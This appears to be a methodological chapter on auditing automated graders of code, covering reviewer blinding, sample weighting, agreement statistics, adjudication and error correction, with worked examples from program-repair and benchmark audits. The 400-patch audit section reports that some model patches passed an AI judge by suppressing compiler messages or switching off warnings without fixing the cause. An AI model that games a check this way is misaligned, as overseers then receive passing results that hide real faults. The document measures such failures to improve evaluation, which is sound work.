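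Researchers can include programs with known faults to measure how many of those faults the reviewers catch. They can use programs that already have a known failing input, or put a fault into a correct program. The oracle should accept the faulty program, because an audit looks for faults that the oracle missed. For CONCUR, the counter with two separate locks would be a good choice.

Suppose the researchers mix 20 programs known to be faulty into the sample and the reviewers reject 16. The reviewers' catch rate is 80%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 58% to 92%. The researchers can use this rough estimate to correct for missed faults. They can also include programs known to be correct to estimate how often reviewers reject good code. METR did roughly this by mixing in merged human patches without labels.

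Adding 115 rejected programs to the CONCUR sample would have doubled the reading. It would also have raised the share of faulty programs, which might have made the reviewers more suspicious than they would be with accepted programs alone. Adding fewer rejected programs is a reasonable compromise, although reviewers could still guess that any given program was accepted and usually be right.

### The 400-patch audit

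An audit from May 2026 shows how blinding reviewers to the verdict works in practice. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fix C and C++ code that fails to compile. They had no tests to run, and a patch can make code compile by deleting something the program needs, so they used a language model, Kimi-K2.5, to judge the patches that compiled. It compared each patch with a trimmed version of the developers' own fix and accepted the patch if the two did the same job.

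The audit covered four versions of the trained model, each from a different training set-up. The researchers drew 100 patches from each version, 50 that the judge had accepted and 50 that it had rejected, for a total of 400. Two reviewers familiar with the build system labelled every patch without knowing the judge's verdict or which version had produced it. A third person decided the cases where they disagreed.

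The two reviewers agreed on 372 of the 400 patches, or 93%. The final labels compare with the judge's verdicts as follows:

| | Reviewers: correct | Reviewers: faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 176 | 24 | 200 |
| Judge rejected | 16 | 184 | 200 |

The judge's precision is 176/200, or 88%, with a Wilson interval of about 83% to 92%. Of the 24 false accepts, 11 suppressed the compiler's message without fixing its cause, 7 changed unrelated behaviour, and 6 used a crude workaround such as switching off a warning. Most of the 16 false rejects were equivalent repairs made in a different place or form.

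Hiding the version mattered because the paper argues that one training set-up works better than the others, and reviewers who knew which patches came from it could have favoured those patches. With the version hidden, the reviewers found 5 false accepts among the 50 accepted patches from the final version and 6 among the 50 from the version it continued from.

Because half of the sample is accepted and half rejected, it gives the precision directly but not the recall. Precision depends only on accepted patches, and within one version each of these had the same chance of selection. (The pooled 88% gives the four versions equal weight, which makes little difference if they had similar numbers of accepted patches.) Recall compares correct patches from both groups, so it depends on how large the groups really are. The figures for the final version show the calculation:

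| | All compiled patches | Read | Correct | Each represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 212 | 50 | 45 | 4.24 |
| Judge rejected | 147 | 50 | 4 | 2.94 |

The unweighted recall is 45 / (45 + 4), or 91.8%. With the weights, it is

(45 × 4.24) / (45 × 4.24 + 4 × 2.94) = 94.2%

The difference is small because the judge accepted not much more than half of the patches. Suppose it had accepted only 100 of 1,000 patches, and reviewers had still found that 90% of the accepted patches and 8% of the rejected ones were correct. Then 90 accepted patches and 72 rejected ones would be correct, so the recall would be only 56%, although the balanced sample would still have shown 91.8%.

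Li, Su and colleagues report an unweighted recall of 91.7% for the four versions together and use it to correct the models' success rates for the judge's mistakes. The final version leads the version it continued from by 5.0 percentage points before their correction and 6.2 after it. Applying the reviewers' findings separately to the accepted and rejected patches gives a lead of 4.3 points with shares pooled across versions, or 5.3 with each version's own shares. The final version leads in every case, but the correction doesn't clearly increase its lead.

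### Authors against independent developers

The audit doesn't show whether less independent reviewers would have reached different verdicts. Researchers in automatic bug repair had argued about reviewer independence years earlier, because the people who built repair tools usually judged both their own tools' patches and those of competing tools. Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, checked such judgments against those of professional developers.

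Le and colleagues recruited 35 developers, with an average of 3.5 years' experience, to judge 189 patches that eight repair tools had produced for 13 Java projects. Three research groups, each of which had built one of the tools, had already labelled these patches. The developers were divided into seven groups of five, so five people judged each patch. Each developer saw the patch beside the original fix, along with the source code and the failing tests, and answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" when asked whether the patch and the fix were equivalent.

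All five developers gave the same definite answer for 118 patches. A majority agreed on 187, and their verdicts matched the authors' labels in 166 cases, or 88.8%:

| Authors' label | Majority: incorrect | Majority: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 133 | 2 |
| Correct | 10 | 33 |
| Unknown | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 152 | 35 |

The authors passed 10 of the 152 patches that the majority called incorrect (6.6%) and rejected 2 of the 35 that it called correct (5.7%). These rates are almost the same, and the majority called over four times as many patches incorrect as correct, so careless but impartial labelling could easily produce the 10 and the 2 without any leniency.

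There are two weak hints that the authors were lenient. If "unknown" also counts as failing to identify a faulty patch, the authors failed on 19 of the 152, or 12.5%. On the patches where all five developers agreed, the authors passed 6 that the developers rejected and rejected none that the developers passed. But if those six disagreements had fallen on patches at random, the chance of all six going in that direction would be about one in four.

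Authors could be strict in general and still favour their own tool. The group behind a tool called S3 labelled all of S3's own 10 patches correct, but only 10 of the 29 from competing tools. S3 may have been better, but checking this would require the developers' verdicts for each tool, which Le and colleagues don't tabulate. They do print one disputed patch, from a tool called Nopol, but the published paper attributes the label "correct" to Nopol's own group in the text and to a rival group in the caption. The developers' responses are public, so someone could still make the comparison, preferably an outsider, since Le and one co-author helped to build S3 and label its patches.

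The Nopol patch also shows why the majority could be wrong. It concerns a stopwatch that should record the time when somebody stops it, but only if it is still running:

```java
if (this.runningState == STATE_RUNNING)   // developers' fix
if (-1 == stopTime)                       // Nopol's patch
```

The two conditions are equivalent only if `stopTime` is −1 whenever the watch is running and never −1 while it is paused. To find out, a reviewer has to check every other method that changes `stopTime`. The developers had agreed to spend up to an hour on about 27 patches, or little more than two minutes each. Someone who had worked on program repair for years might well do better.

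Automatically generated tests give some evidence on who was right. They found behaviour that differed from the original fix in one of the ten patches that only the authors had judged correct, and in three that the authors had marked "unknown". All four results support the developers. However, such tests can only show that a patch differs from the original fix, so they could not have shown that the authors were right about any of the ten.

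Le and colleagues also emailed 11 developers who had disagreed with their group's majority and asked them to re-examine the patch, without mentioning the disagreement. Of the eight who replied, five changed their answer to match the majority. This suggests that a single developer's verdict was often a mistake and that taking the majority of five removed many of these errors. But the follow-up didn't test the cases in which the authors disagreed with the majority.

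The study is good evidence that authors who publish their labels are not wildly unreliable. It can't isolate the effect of having an interest in the result, because the authors and the developers also differed in expertise and probably in the time they took. Le and colleagues warn that authors' unpublished labels may be worse.

### What clinical trials show about blinding

Some medical trials come much closer to isolating the effect, because someone who knows the treatment and someone who doesn't both assess the same patients. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) combined 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes called for judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

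A trial's odds ratio is the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so a value below 1 favours the treatment. The odds ratios from non-blinded assessors were on average 0.64 times those from blinded assessors (interval 0.43 to 0.96). A treatment with an odds ratio of 0.80 according to blinded assessors would therefore have an odds ratio of about 0.51 according to non-blinded ones.

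The non-blinded assessors recorded 26% fewer bad outcomes overall, 984 instead of 1,335. The gap was 35% among patients who had the new treatment and 18% among the others. The assessors were too optimistic about both groups, but particularly about the patients whose recovery would support the treatment.

In the median trial, reclassifying just 3% of the patients would have removed this bias. The two kinds of assessor agreed on a median of 78% of patients, so a fairly high rate of agreement doesn't rule out a substantial bias.

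Other studies found that a lack of blinding made much less difference. Moustgaard (2020) examined 142 meta-analyses and found no evidence that it changed the estimated effects on average. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024) compared 858 trials and found a ratio of 1.00 (interval 0.94 to 1.07) for unblinded assessors, and 1.01 even for subjective outcomes. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) also reports a negligible effect when it pools objective and subjective outcomes.

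The difference is probably due largely to method. A comparison of blinded trials with unblinded ones also picks up every other difference between them, which can hide a bias or make one appear where none exists. Most of those differences disappear when a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same patients. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023) reports moderate certainty that unblinded assessors exaggerate benefits in within-trial comparisons of yes-or-no outcomes, but low certainty in comparisons between trials. A meta-analysis cited in *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* found a similar pattern in animal studies of multiple sclerosis, where those without blinded assessment reported effects about 40% larger.

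For an audit that estimates a single precision, the most relevant clinical figure is the 26% of bad outcomes that non-blinded assessors missed. If the CONCUR reviewers had missed faults at that rate, the nine they found would imply about 12, and the precision would be about 89% instead of 92%. This only gives a sense of scale. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their average as a correction factor, because the bias varied greatly between trials and sometimes went the other way.

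The clinical results apply more directly when an audit compares two systems. For example, authors might review 100 accepted programs from their own model and 100 from a rival, with 20 faulty programs in each set. If they miss 35% of the faulty programs from their own model and 18% of those from the rival, they find 13 and about 16. Their model then appears to have a precision of 87% and the rival 84%, although the true figure for both is 80%. Hiding the models' names from the reviewers would prevent most of this bias.

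Code reviewers have a big advantage over doctors because they can often run the program again. A reviewer who must show a wrong output has much less room for wishful thinking than one who only needs to form an impression. The clinical evidence is therefore most relevant to judgments that reviewers can't check by running code, such as whether two threads "interact" enough to satisfy the prompt.

### The case for informed authors

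The people who wrote the benchmark may still be the best reviewers. They know what each task was meant to test and have already seen many wrong solutions. A general Java developer could easily miss a concurrency fault that someone who had written 115 reference solutions would spot. Outside review also takes a lot of labor. Le and colleagues needed 35 people for up to an hour each to label 189 small patches.

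Reviewers need the task, the libraries' documentation and the results of running the program to review well, so blinding should not withhold these. It should withhold the model's name and the oracle's verdict, because a careful reader can learn anything they reveal about the code from the code itself. Authors can review without seeing either, as KernelAudit's reviewers did with the verdicts, so expertise and blinding are mostly compatible. The remaining source of bias is the authors' own hopes for the result, and pairing each author with an outside reviewer would provide a check on those.

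An experiment could measure how much those hopes matter. Several benchmark teams would each review programs from their own benchmark, and equally experienced outsiders would review the same programs. The experimenters would first have to establish which programs were faulty, by finding failing inputs or planting the faults. For each review, they would randomly choose whether to show the reviewer the oracle's verdict. All reviewers would otherwise have the same materials and time.

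The possible explanations predict different results:

- If authors favour their own oracle, they will miss more faults when they know that it accepted the program, and this effect will be larger for them than for outsiders.
- If authors are simply lenient, they will miss more faults than outsiders whether or not they see the verdict, and they will also reject fewer correct programs.
- If authors have greater expertise, they will catch more faults than outsiders without rejecting more correct programs.

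More than one of these could be true. The experiment would need about 135 readings of faulty programs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 80% to 65%. It would need somewhat more if several people read the same program, because they are likely to miss the same faults.

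## Measuring agreement and settling disagreements

Huang and colleagues did not publish how often the two CONCUR reviewers disagreed. Suppose that the reviewers had kept their separate verdicts on the 115 programs and that the records looked like this:

| | B: correct | B: faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 102 | 5 | 107 |
| A: faulty | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 106 | 9 | 115 |

Reviewers A and B disagree about nine programs. The researchers need a fair measure of how well the two agreed, and they have to decide how the nine programs count towards the precision. They also have to consider faults that both reviewers missed, since nobody will discuss a program that both passed.

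### Three measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of programs on which the reviewers gave the same verdict. Here it is (102 + 4) / 115, or 92.2%. (CONCUR's precision is also 106 out of 115, but that is a coincidence.)

Agreement on each class, or specific agreement, treats the two verdicts separately:

agreement on "faulty" = 2 × 4 / (8 + 9) = 47%

agreement on "correct" = 2 × 102 / (107 + 106) = 96%

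Together, the two reviewers gave 17 "faulty" verdicts, and in 8 of those cases the other reviewer agreed. So when one reviewer rejects a program, the other also rejects it slightly less than half the time.

Cohen's kappa compares the raw agreement with the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance. Reviewer A passes 93.0% of the programs and B passes 92.2%. If they had handed out verdicts at those rates without reading any code, they would both have said "correct" for about 85.8% of the programs and "faulty" for 0.5%, which makes 86.3% agreement. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to 100% they covered:

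kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.922 − 0.863) / (1 − 0.863) = 0.43

A paper could therefore describe the same pair of reviewers with a figure of 92%, 47% or 0.43.

### Why kappa falls when most programs are correct

Kappa is low here mainly because the reviewers passed nearly every program. If they had disagreed on the same nine programs but agreed that 53 of the other 106 were correct and 53 were faulty, the expected agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.84.

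Two audits from 2026 show the effect with real reviewers. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.5% agreement on 200 records and a kappa of 0.95. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.7% agreement on 300 cases but a kappa of only 0.83. The first sample had equal numbers of two kinds of record, while about 93% of the cases in the second belonged to one class.

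Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, works out how this happens. Take two reviewers who each judge 95% of programs correctly, whether the program is good or bad, and who make their mistakes independently. They agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of any set of programs. The other measures depend on how many of the programs are faulty:

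| Programs that are faulty | Raw agreement | Kappa | Agreement on "faulty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 90.5% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 66% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.45 | 50% |
| 2% | 90.5% | 0.25 | 30% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in every row, so a low kappa doesn't prove that they were careless. But it does reflect a real problem. When 5% of the programs are faulty, these reviewers reject as many correct programs as faulty ones, so half of their rejections are wrong. Agreement on "faulty" makes this easy to see, while raw agreement doesn't show it at all.

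Gwet thinks kappa overestimates chance agreement because it treats every verdict as a possible guess, whereas reviewers probably guess only on the hard cases. Gwet's alternative, AC1, calculates chance agreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of programs that the reviewers pass. In the CONCUR-sized example, p is 92.6%, chance agreement falls to 13.7% and AC1 is 0.91.

AC1 may overstate agreement when nearly all cases fall in one class. In Gwet's example, both reviewers put 118 of 125 cases in the "plus" class and disagreed on the other 7, so they never agreed on a "minus". Kappa is slightly negative for this table, but AC1 is 0.94. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* notes that AC1 stays very close to raw agreement when all the agreement lies in one class. An audit of a good grader could easily produce such a table, and an AC1 of 0.94 would not show that the reviewers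 never agreed on a fault.

### What to report

Readers learn more from the four numbers in the table than from any statistic calculated from them. De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013) make this point about medical diagnoses in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ*, and recommend agreement on each class as the best summary. They credit Cicchetti and Feinstein with bringing this measure back into medical use. In 1990, Cicchetti and Feinstein had drawn attention to the odd combination of high agreement and low kappa.

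Kappa measures how well two doctors can tell the classes apart in a particular group of patients. But a doctor who has just made a diagnosis wants to know how likely a colleague is to agree with it, which kappa doesn't measure. Similarly, someone who reads that nine accepted programs are faulty wants to know how likely another reviewer is to agree. Kappa is more useful in a pilot round, where the researchers want to find out whether their written rules let reviewers distinguish correct programs from faulty ones at all.

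The full table also shows whether one reviewer was stricter. If B had rejected all nine disputed programs and A had passed them, A would have found 4 faults and B 13. Readers would want that difference explained, but kappa would have risen only slightly, from 0.43 to 0.44.

Researchers should fill in the table before the reviewers discuss their verdicts, because agreement after a discussion doesn't show that the reviewers agreed independently. They should also report how many programs each figure depends on. The 47% is based on only the 13 programs that at least one reviewer rejected, so a few different verdicts would have changed it a lot.

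### Nine disputed programs

The reviewers agreed that 102 programs are correct and 4 are faulty. The precision depends on what happens to the other nine. To make the comparison concrete, suppose that reviewers can demonstrate a fault in three of them, and that an adjudicator would call five of them faulty:

| Treatment of the disputes | Counted as correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 102 of 106 | 96.2% |
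| Count as faulty only with a proven fault | 108 of 115 | 93.9% |
| Accept the adjudicator's decisions | 106 of 115 | 92.2% |
| Count every objection as a fault | 102 of 115 | 88.7% |
| Leave them open | 102 to 111 of 115 | 88.7% to 96.5% |

Settling the disagreements by discussion or majority vote would give a figure within the range in the last row. That range is 7.8 percentage points wide, although the reviewers disagreed about only nine programs.

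### Discussion and the Chart-3 patch

Many disagreements come from oversights, which discussion settles quickly. A reviewer who overlooked a requirement will usually concede when a colleague shows them the line that breaks it. But the more confident or senior reviewer may win the discussion even when they are wrong. If both reviewers want the oracle to look accurate, they may also settle too readily on "correct".

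The disputed patch that three repair tools produced, which a panel of outside developers rejected and the creators of two of the tools later agreed was correct, shows how hard it can be to tell a good discussion from a bad one. The bug, known as Chart-3, is in JFreeChart, a Java library for drawing charts. When a program copied part of a data series, the copy kept the smallest and largest values of the original series. The developers cleared both values whenever the program made a copy:

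```java
copy.minY = Double.NaN;
copy.maxY = Double.NaN;
```

The tools left the copying alone and added a line to the method that puts an item into a series:

```java
findBoundsByIteration();
```

This line recalculates the smallest and largest values from the items already in the series. According to *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, the analysts of a tool called Arja originally called the patch correct, those of DeepRepair called it wrong, and those of JGenProg could not decide. The DeepRepair and JGenProg teams settled on "correct" after discussing it by email.

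A sceptic could say that two teams had persuaded each other to accept a verdict that favoured their own tools. Matias Martinez, the lead author of the JGenProg study, also co-wrote the paper that reports the discussion. The paper gives the outcome without the reasoning, so readers can't check the verdict.

However, the code seems to support the authors. The copy starts out empty, so the first recalculation should clear the old values just as the developers' fix does. Later recalculations waste time but don't change the result. A reviewer has to follow the copying and adding methods together to see this, and the outside developers had little time for each patch. DeepRepair's analysts also judged their own tool's patch wrong at first, which doesn't suggest that they were lenient.

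If this reading is right, the discussion corrected the outside panel's mistake. But nobody could have known that from the two teams' agreement. Reviewers who settle a dispute by talking should write down the deciding argument so that someone else can test it.

### Adjudication and majority votes

An adjudicator has no earlier verdict to defend and can give a decision on every case. Adjudication is therefore a good default, but it means one person decides the hardest programs. In KernelAudit, a third person decided almost a quarter of the sampled records. In the example with nine disputes, the estimates from a very lenient adjudicator and a very strict one could differ by the full 7.8 points.

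Adjudicators who see only disputed programs know that a reviewer found a problem in each one, which may make them more suspicious than the original reviewers. Mixing in some programs on which the reviewers agreed would reduce this bias. The adjudicator should see both reviewers' reasons but not their names, because knowing the names would give the better-known reviewer an advantage.

A majority vote depends less on any one person. It needs at least three reviewers for each program, so it is expensive, and it works best for faults that most competent people would notice. If each of three reviewers has an 80% chance of spotting a fault, and they work independently, the majority catches it about 90% of the time. Dissenters changed their minds in the study by Le and colleagues, which suggests that many minority verdicts are slips.

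Voting works badly for subtle faults. If each reviewer has only a 30% chance of noticing a race between two threads, a majority of three will catch it 22% of the time, less often than a single reviewer would. At least one of the three will notice it 66% of the time, but the other two will usually outvote that person. In code review, the reviewer who found something often knows more than the two who didn't, so a team that votes should let that reviewer explain the fault before the vote.

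### A proven fault decides

Some teams settle disagreements by evidence instead of by vote. If one reviewer can show a failing input or the line that breaks a requirement, the team counts the program as faulty, no matter how many others passed it. This keeps subtle findings that a vote would discard.

The resulting precision is an upper limit because only proven faults count against it. In the example, the reviewers could prove only three faults, while the adjudicator saw five. The result also depends on how long people search for proof, so researchers should give every disputed program a similar amount of time.

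A supposed proof can be wrong too. In *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, automatically generated tests raised false alarms on 6 of 257 patches, sometimes because the test used an input that the code was never meant to handle. If the team accepts any objection without proof, every false alarm by either reviewer counts as a fault. This rule gives the lowest precision in the table, 88.7%.

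### Dropping the disputed cases

Dropping disputed programs favours neither reviewer, but it amounts to assuming that they are correct as often as the others. In the example, this would mean about 96% of the nine are correct, although a reviewer found something wrong with every one of them.

Song and colleagues studied AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. An AI judge read records of attempts that the benchmark had accepted and flagged those that seemed to have succeeded by luck. For example, an agent might give up without an answer, and the benchmark would count that as "not applicable". Two reviewers checked 100 flagged and 100 unflagged records. They disagreed on five and could not reach a conclusion on another.

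The paper leaves out those six records and reports that 91.5% of the judge's remaining flags were right, since the reviewers confirmed 86 of 94. The published counts show that the judge had flagged all six missing records. Depending on how those would have turned out, the true figure for the sample is between 86% and 92%, which puts the reported figure almost at the top of the range.

The effect is larger on one of the five websites, an administration site for an online shop. The reviewers confirmed 13 flags there, rejected 3 and left 4 unsettled. The share of confirmed flags is 81% without the unsettled ones, but could be anywhere from 65% to 85% with them. This recalculation is possible because Song and colleagues state that they excluded the unsettled cases and that their statistics don't correct for it.

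### Leaving disputes open

Liang and colleagues chose not to settle disagreements between their reviewers. They were studying language models that write test inputs for programming contest problems. They ran each input on one accepted program to get the expected answer, then checked that answer against other accepted programs. When the programs disagreed, the most likely explanation was that the input broke the rules of the problem, such as by including a negative number where the statement allows only positive ones. To test that explanation, two doctoral students independently reviewed 300 of the 1,110 inputs on which programs disagreed, without knowing how any program had behaved.

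The two reviewers could choose among five labels, including "out of domain" and "malformed", and gave different labels to 25 inputs. In 18 of those cases, they agreed that the input was invalid but disagreed about why. On the main question of whether an input was valid, they disagreed about only 7 inputs, and both called 275 invalid and 18 valid. We can expect the same in an audit of programs, since two reviewers may describe a fault differently and still agree that the program is faulty.

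After weighting the sample, Liang and colleagues report that both reviewers judged 94.4% of the inputs invalid and 3.6% valid. They leave the other 2% unassigned. Counting these either way gives between 94.4% and 96.4% invalid, so resolving the disagreements would hardly change the conclusion. The researchers set aside 67 inputs for later adjudication, including all the disagreements and all the inputs that both reviewers had called valid.

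Bounds are less helpful when reviewers leave many cases open. Readers learn little about the precision, for example, from the range of 37% to 74% for the patches that Zhang and colleagues checked. The bounds also don't include sampling error. For the nine disputes among 115 programs, the lower limit of the Wilson interval is 81.6% if every disputed program is faulty, and the upper limit is 98.6% if every one is correct. A team that used an adjudicator could report a precision of 92.2% along with the bounds of 88.7% and 96.5%, so that readers can see how much depended on the adjudicator.

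### Faults that both reviewers miss

Suppose that 15 of the 115 programs are faulty, and that both reviewers identify the same nine and miss the same six. They agree on every program, so their raw agreement is 100%, kappa is 1, and they have no disagreements to discuss or send to an adjudicator. They report a precision of 106/115, or 92.2%, but the true precision is 100/115, or 87.0%.

This could easily happen, because reviewers of the same program usually read the same prompt, compare the program with the same reference solution and follow the same protocol. If the protocol doesn't include a check for harmful thread orders, both reviewers may omit it. Liang and colleagues warn that their two doctoral students may share training and habits of interpretation, even though neither saw the other's answers.

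Medical researchers had a related problem with a practice called discrepant analysis. In the 1990s, they compared new genetic tests for chlamydia with the older method of growing the bacteria in a laboratory, which missed some infections. When the two methods disagreed about a patient, researchers often used a third test to decide which was right, but they did not retest patients on whom the methods agreed. Statisticians objected that this made the new test look better than it was, because a retest could turn an apparent mistake by the new test into a success, but nobody was looking for infections that both methods had missed.

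A code audit does the same thing if one reviewer reads every program and a colleague checks only the rejections. Suppose the first reviewer rejects the nine faulty programs and three correct ones, which gives an estimated precision of 103/115, or 89.6%. The colleague correctly reverses the three false alarms, but this raises the estimate to 92.2%, further from the true 87.0%, because the false alarms had offset some of the missed faults. To avoid this, the colleague also has to check some of the programs that the first reviewer passed.

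### Correcting for known error rates

If researchers know how often the reviewers make each kind of mistake, they can correct the precision. Let θ be the true share of faulty programs, s the share of faulty programs that the audit catches, and a the share of correct programs that it wrongly rejects. The share that the audit reports as faulty, f, is

f = θ × s + (1 − θ) × a

Gwet uses the same relationship to study agreement. Solving it for θ gives

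θ = (f − a) / (s − a)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

In the example, the reviewers catch 9 of the 15 faulty programs, so s is 0.6, and they make no false alarms, so a is 0. They report 7.8% of the programs as faulty. The correction gives 0.078 / 0.6, or 13.0%, and the estimated precision drops from 92.2% to the true value of 87.0%.

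False alarms can reverse the direction of the error. Suppose a stricter pair catches 12 of the 15 faulty programs but also rejects 10 of the 100 correct ones. They report 22 faulty programs and a precision of 80.9%, which is too low. Here s is 0.8 and a is 0.1, so the corrected share of faulty programs is (0.191 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1), which is again 13.0%, and the corrected precision is 87.0%.

Correct programs greatly outnumber faulty ones, so even a low false-alarm rate has a large effect. If the reviewers missed 40% of the faulty programs and wrongly rejected only 6% of the correct ones, the six misses and six false alarms would cancel out, and the reported precision would be correct only by chance.

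In practice, researchers have to estimate both rates. If the catch rate is 80%, as in the earlier example of 20 planted faults, and there are no false alarms, an audit that found nine faults would have a corrected precision of 90.2%. Varying only the catch rate across its interval would give a corrected precision between 86.5% and 91.5%.

The assumed false-alarm rate matters even more. If the reviewers wrongly reject 5% of correct programs, the corrected precision is 96.2% instead of 90.2%. At 10%, the formula gives a negative number of faulty programs, which usually means the assumed false-alarm rate is too high. Researchers should therefore probably include more known correct programs than planted faults. The two rates should also describe the final verdicts after any discussion or adjudication, since f is calculated from those verdicts.

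### Estimating errors from the verdicts alone

An auditor can sometimes estimate the number of missed faults without planting any. In the table at the start of this section, reviewer A rejected eight programs and B rejected four of those eight. If all the rejections were justified, B seems to catch about half of the faults. B found nine faults, so there should be about 18. The two reviewers found 13 between them, which leaves about five that neither noticed. The precision would then be about 84%. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch.

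A model that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979 extends this to several reviewers who may also raise false alarms. It gives every reviewer their own catch rate and false-alarm rate, and treats the true status of each program as unknown. A computer can then fit the model in rounds:

1. Take the majority verdict on each program as a provisional answer.
2. Calculate each reviewer's error rates by comparing their verdicts with the provisional answers.
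3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each program is faulty, so that more accurate reviewers count for more.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

Two reviewers' verdicts are not enough to estimate the share of faulty programs and each reviewer's rates of missed faults and false alarms. Those are five unknowns, but a table of the verdicts gives only three independent numbers. Three reviewers give seven numbers for seven unknowns. The capture-recapture calculation used to count fish works with two reviewers only because it assumes that neither made a false alarm.

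Both methods assume that, once the true status of the program is fixed, reviewers make their mistakes independently, so B is no more likely than usual to miss a fault that A missed. Gwet makes the same assumption, and the table of reviewers who are right 95% of the time is based on it too. The assumption is doubtful for code because some faults are much harder to see than others. A fault that A missed is probably one of the hard ones, so B is likely to miss it too, and the methods tend to underestimate the number of faults that remain.

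The model can fail badly when reviewers make the same mistakes. In the example with 15 faulty programs, suppose that three reviewers all find the same nine and miss the other six. The data then contain 106 programs that everyone passed and 9 that everyone rejected, which is exactly what three perfect reviewers would have produced if only nine programs had been faulty. The model will therefore estimate that precision was 92.2% and that the reviewers made no errors, and adding more reviewers who miss the same six faults won't change these estimates. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence from outside the original reviews.

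### Re-reviewing cases on which reviewers agreed

A direct remedy is to have someone else review a sample of the agreed cases from the beginning. Ding and Wu did this in November 2026 for *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*. CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent tries to reproduce a known security flaw by writing an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one. Ding and Wu wanted to know whether each task's materials, such as the description, the patch and the two program versions, all concerned the same flaw.

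The language model deepseek-flash labelled every task twice with the same prompt, without seeing its first answer the second time. The two rounds agreed on 1,400 tasks, or 92.9%. Two experts independently reviewed each of the other 107, and a third decided when they differed. For four of the 107 tasks, the final label matched neither of the model's answers, so choosing either one would have given the wrong result.

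Ding and Wu did not treat the 92.9% as a measure of accuracy, because the same model with the same prompt can easily make the same mistake twice. They sampled 90 of the agreed tasks and gave each one to two reviewers, who saw neither the labels nor the model's reports:

| Label from both rounds | Tasks | Re-reviewed | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency found | 1,134 | 40 | 0 |
| A matching flaw remains in the repaired version | 149 | 25 | 2 |
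| Description and patch both concern another flaw | 98 | 18 | 0 |
| Misleading description or unrelated patch | 19 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 1,400 | 90 | 2 |

The re-review changed 2 of the 90 labels, or 2.2%. This raw share overstates the error rate because the researchers deliberately sampled more of the problem labels. Both changes came from the group of 149, of which 25 were re-reviewed, so the weighted estimate is 149 × 2/25, or about 12 wrong labels among the 1,400 (0.85%).

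In one of the two mistakes, the model had looked at the patch and missed a later repair already in the supposedly fixed version. In the other, it had found a remaining flaw in a different function from the one the description named. Both tasks were labeled as cases where the developers had repaired one copy of some code and left a similar copy unrepaired. The final audit still has 44 labels of that kind, and checking all of them would be a sensible next step.

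The result is much weaker evidence about problems that both rounds missed. Any task with such a problem would be among the 1,134 with no inconsistency found, and the reviewers read only 40 of these. They found no mistakes in the 40, but Ding and Wu calculate that up to about 7.5% of the 1,134 could still be wrong. That would be 85 tasks, which would increase the audit's count of 338 inconsistent tasks by a quarter. Ding and Wu say that 0.85% is not an upper limit, and they don't subtract the estimated errors from their totals. The 7.5% limit also leaves out any mistakes by the re-reviewers.

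An audit of accepted programs should devote more of its re-reviewing to programs that both reviewers passed, because the missed faults are in those programs. The new reviewers need something the original pair lacked, such as more time, different expertise or a set of tests to run. Two more people who skim the code with the same checklist would probably overlook the same faults.

In the example with six missed faults, the researchers might re-review 30 of the 106 passed programs and find two that are faulty. Scaling that rate to all 106 suggests about seven missed faults and a precision of 86%, much closer to the true 87.0% than the original 92.2%. The estimate is rough, since the Wilson interval for 2 out of 30 gives a precision between about 73% and 90%. A random sample of 30 also has a 13% chance of containing none of the six faulty programs. With a sample of 50, that chance drops to about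 2%.

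## Human reading, executable counterexamples and AI auditors

A task on the contest site AtCoder asks for the length of the longest substring that occurs twice in a string without overlapping. AtCoder's tests accepted a program that answers 0 for the string "aa". The letter "a" occurs twice, so the answer should be 1. Anyone who runs the program can confirm the error in seconds, and even two reviewers who both missed it would have to concede it.

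Xie and colleagues, who give this example, count only faults with such an input. This avoids most arguments between reviewers, but it excludes every fault for which nobody has found such an input or could write one.

### What a failing input proves

A correct program gives the right output for every input the task allows, so a single failure shows that a program is faulty if two conditions hold.

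A counterexample must use an input that the task allows. In some contest tasks, a program must put jobs that depend on one another in order, and the input is guaranteed to have no loops in the dependencies. A program that hangs on an input with a loop has not failed such a task.

The expected output also has to be right. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a benchmark task with an "is not one of" operator. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return true. The benchmark's test expects false, so a correct implementation fails it.

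A search that finds no failing input is much weaker evidence than one that does. The faulty leap-year function checks only whether the year divides by 4, so by the modern rule it is wrong for 18 of the years from 1 to 2400. Somebody who tried 100 years at random from that range would have about a 47% chance of seeing no error, while somebody who knew the rule would try 1900 first and find the fault at once.

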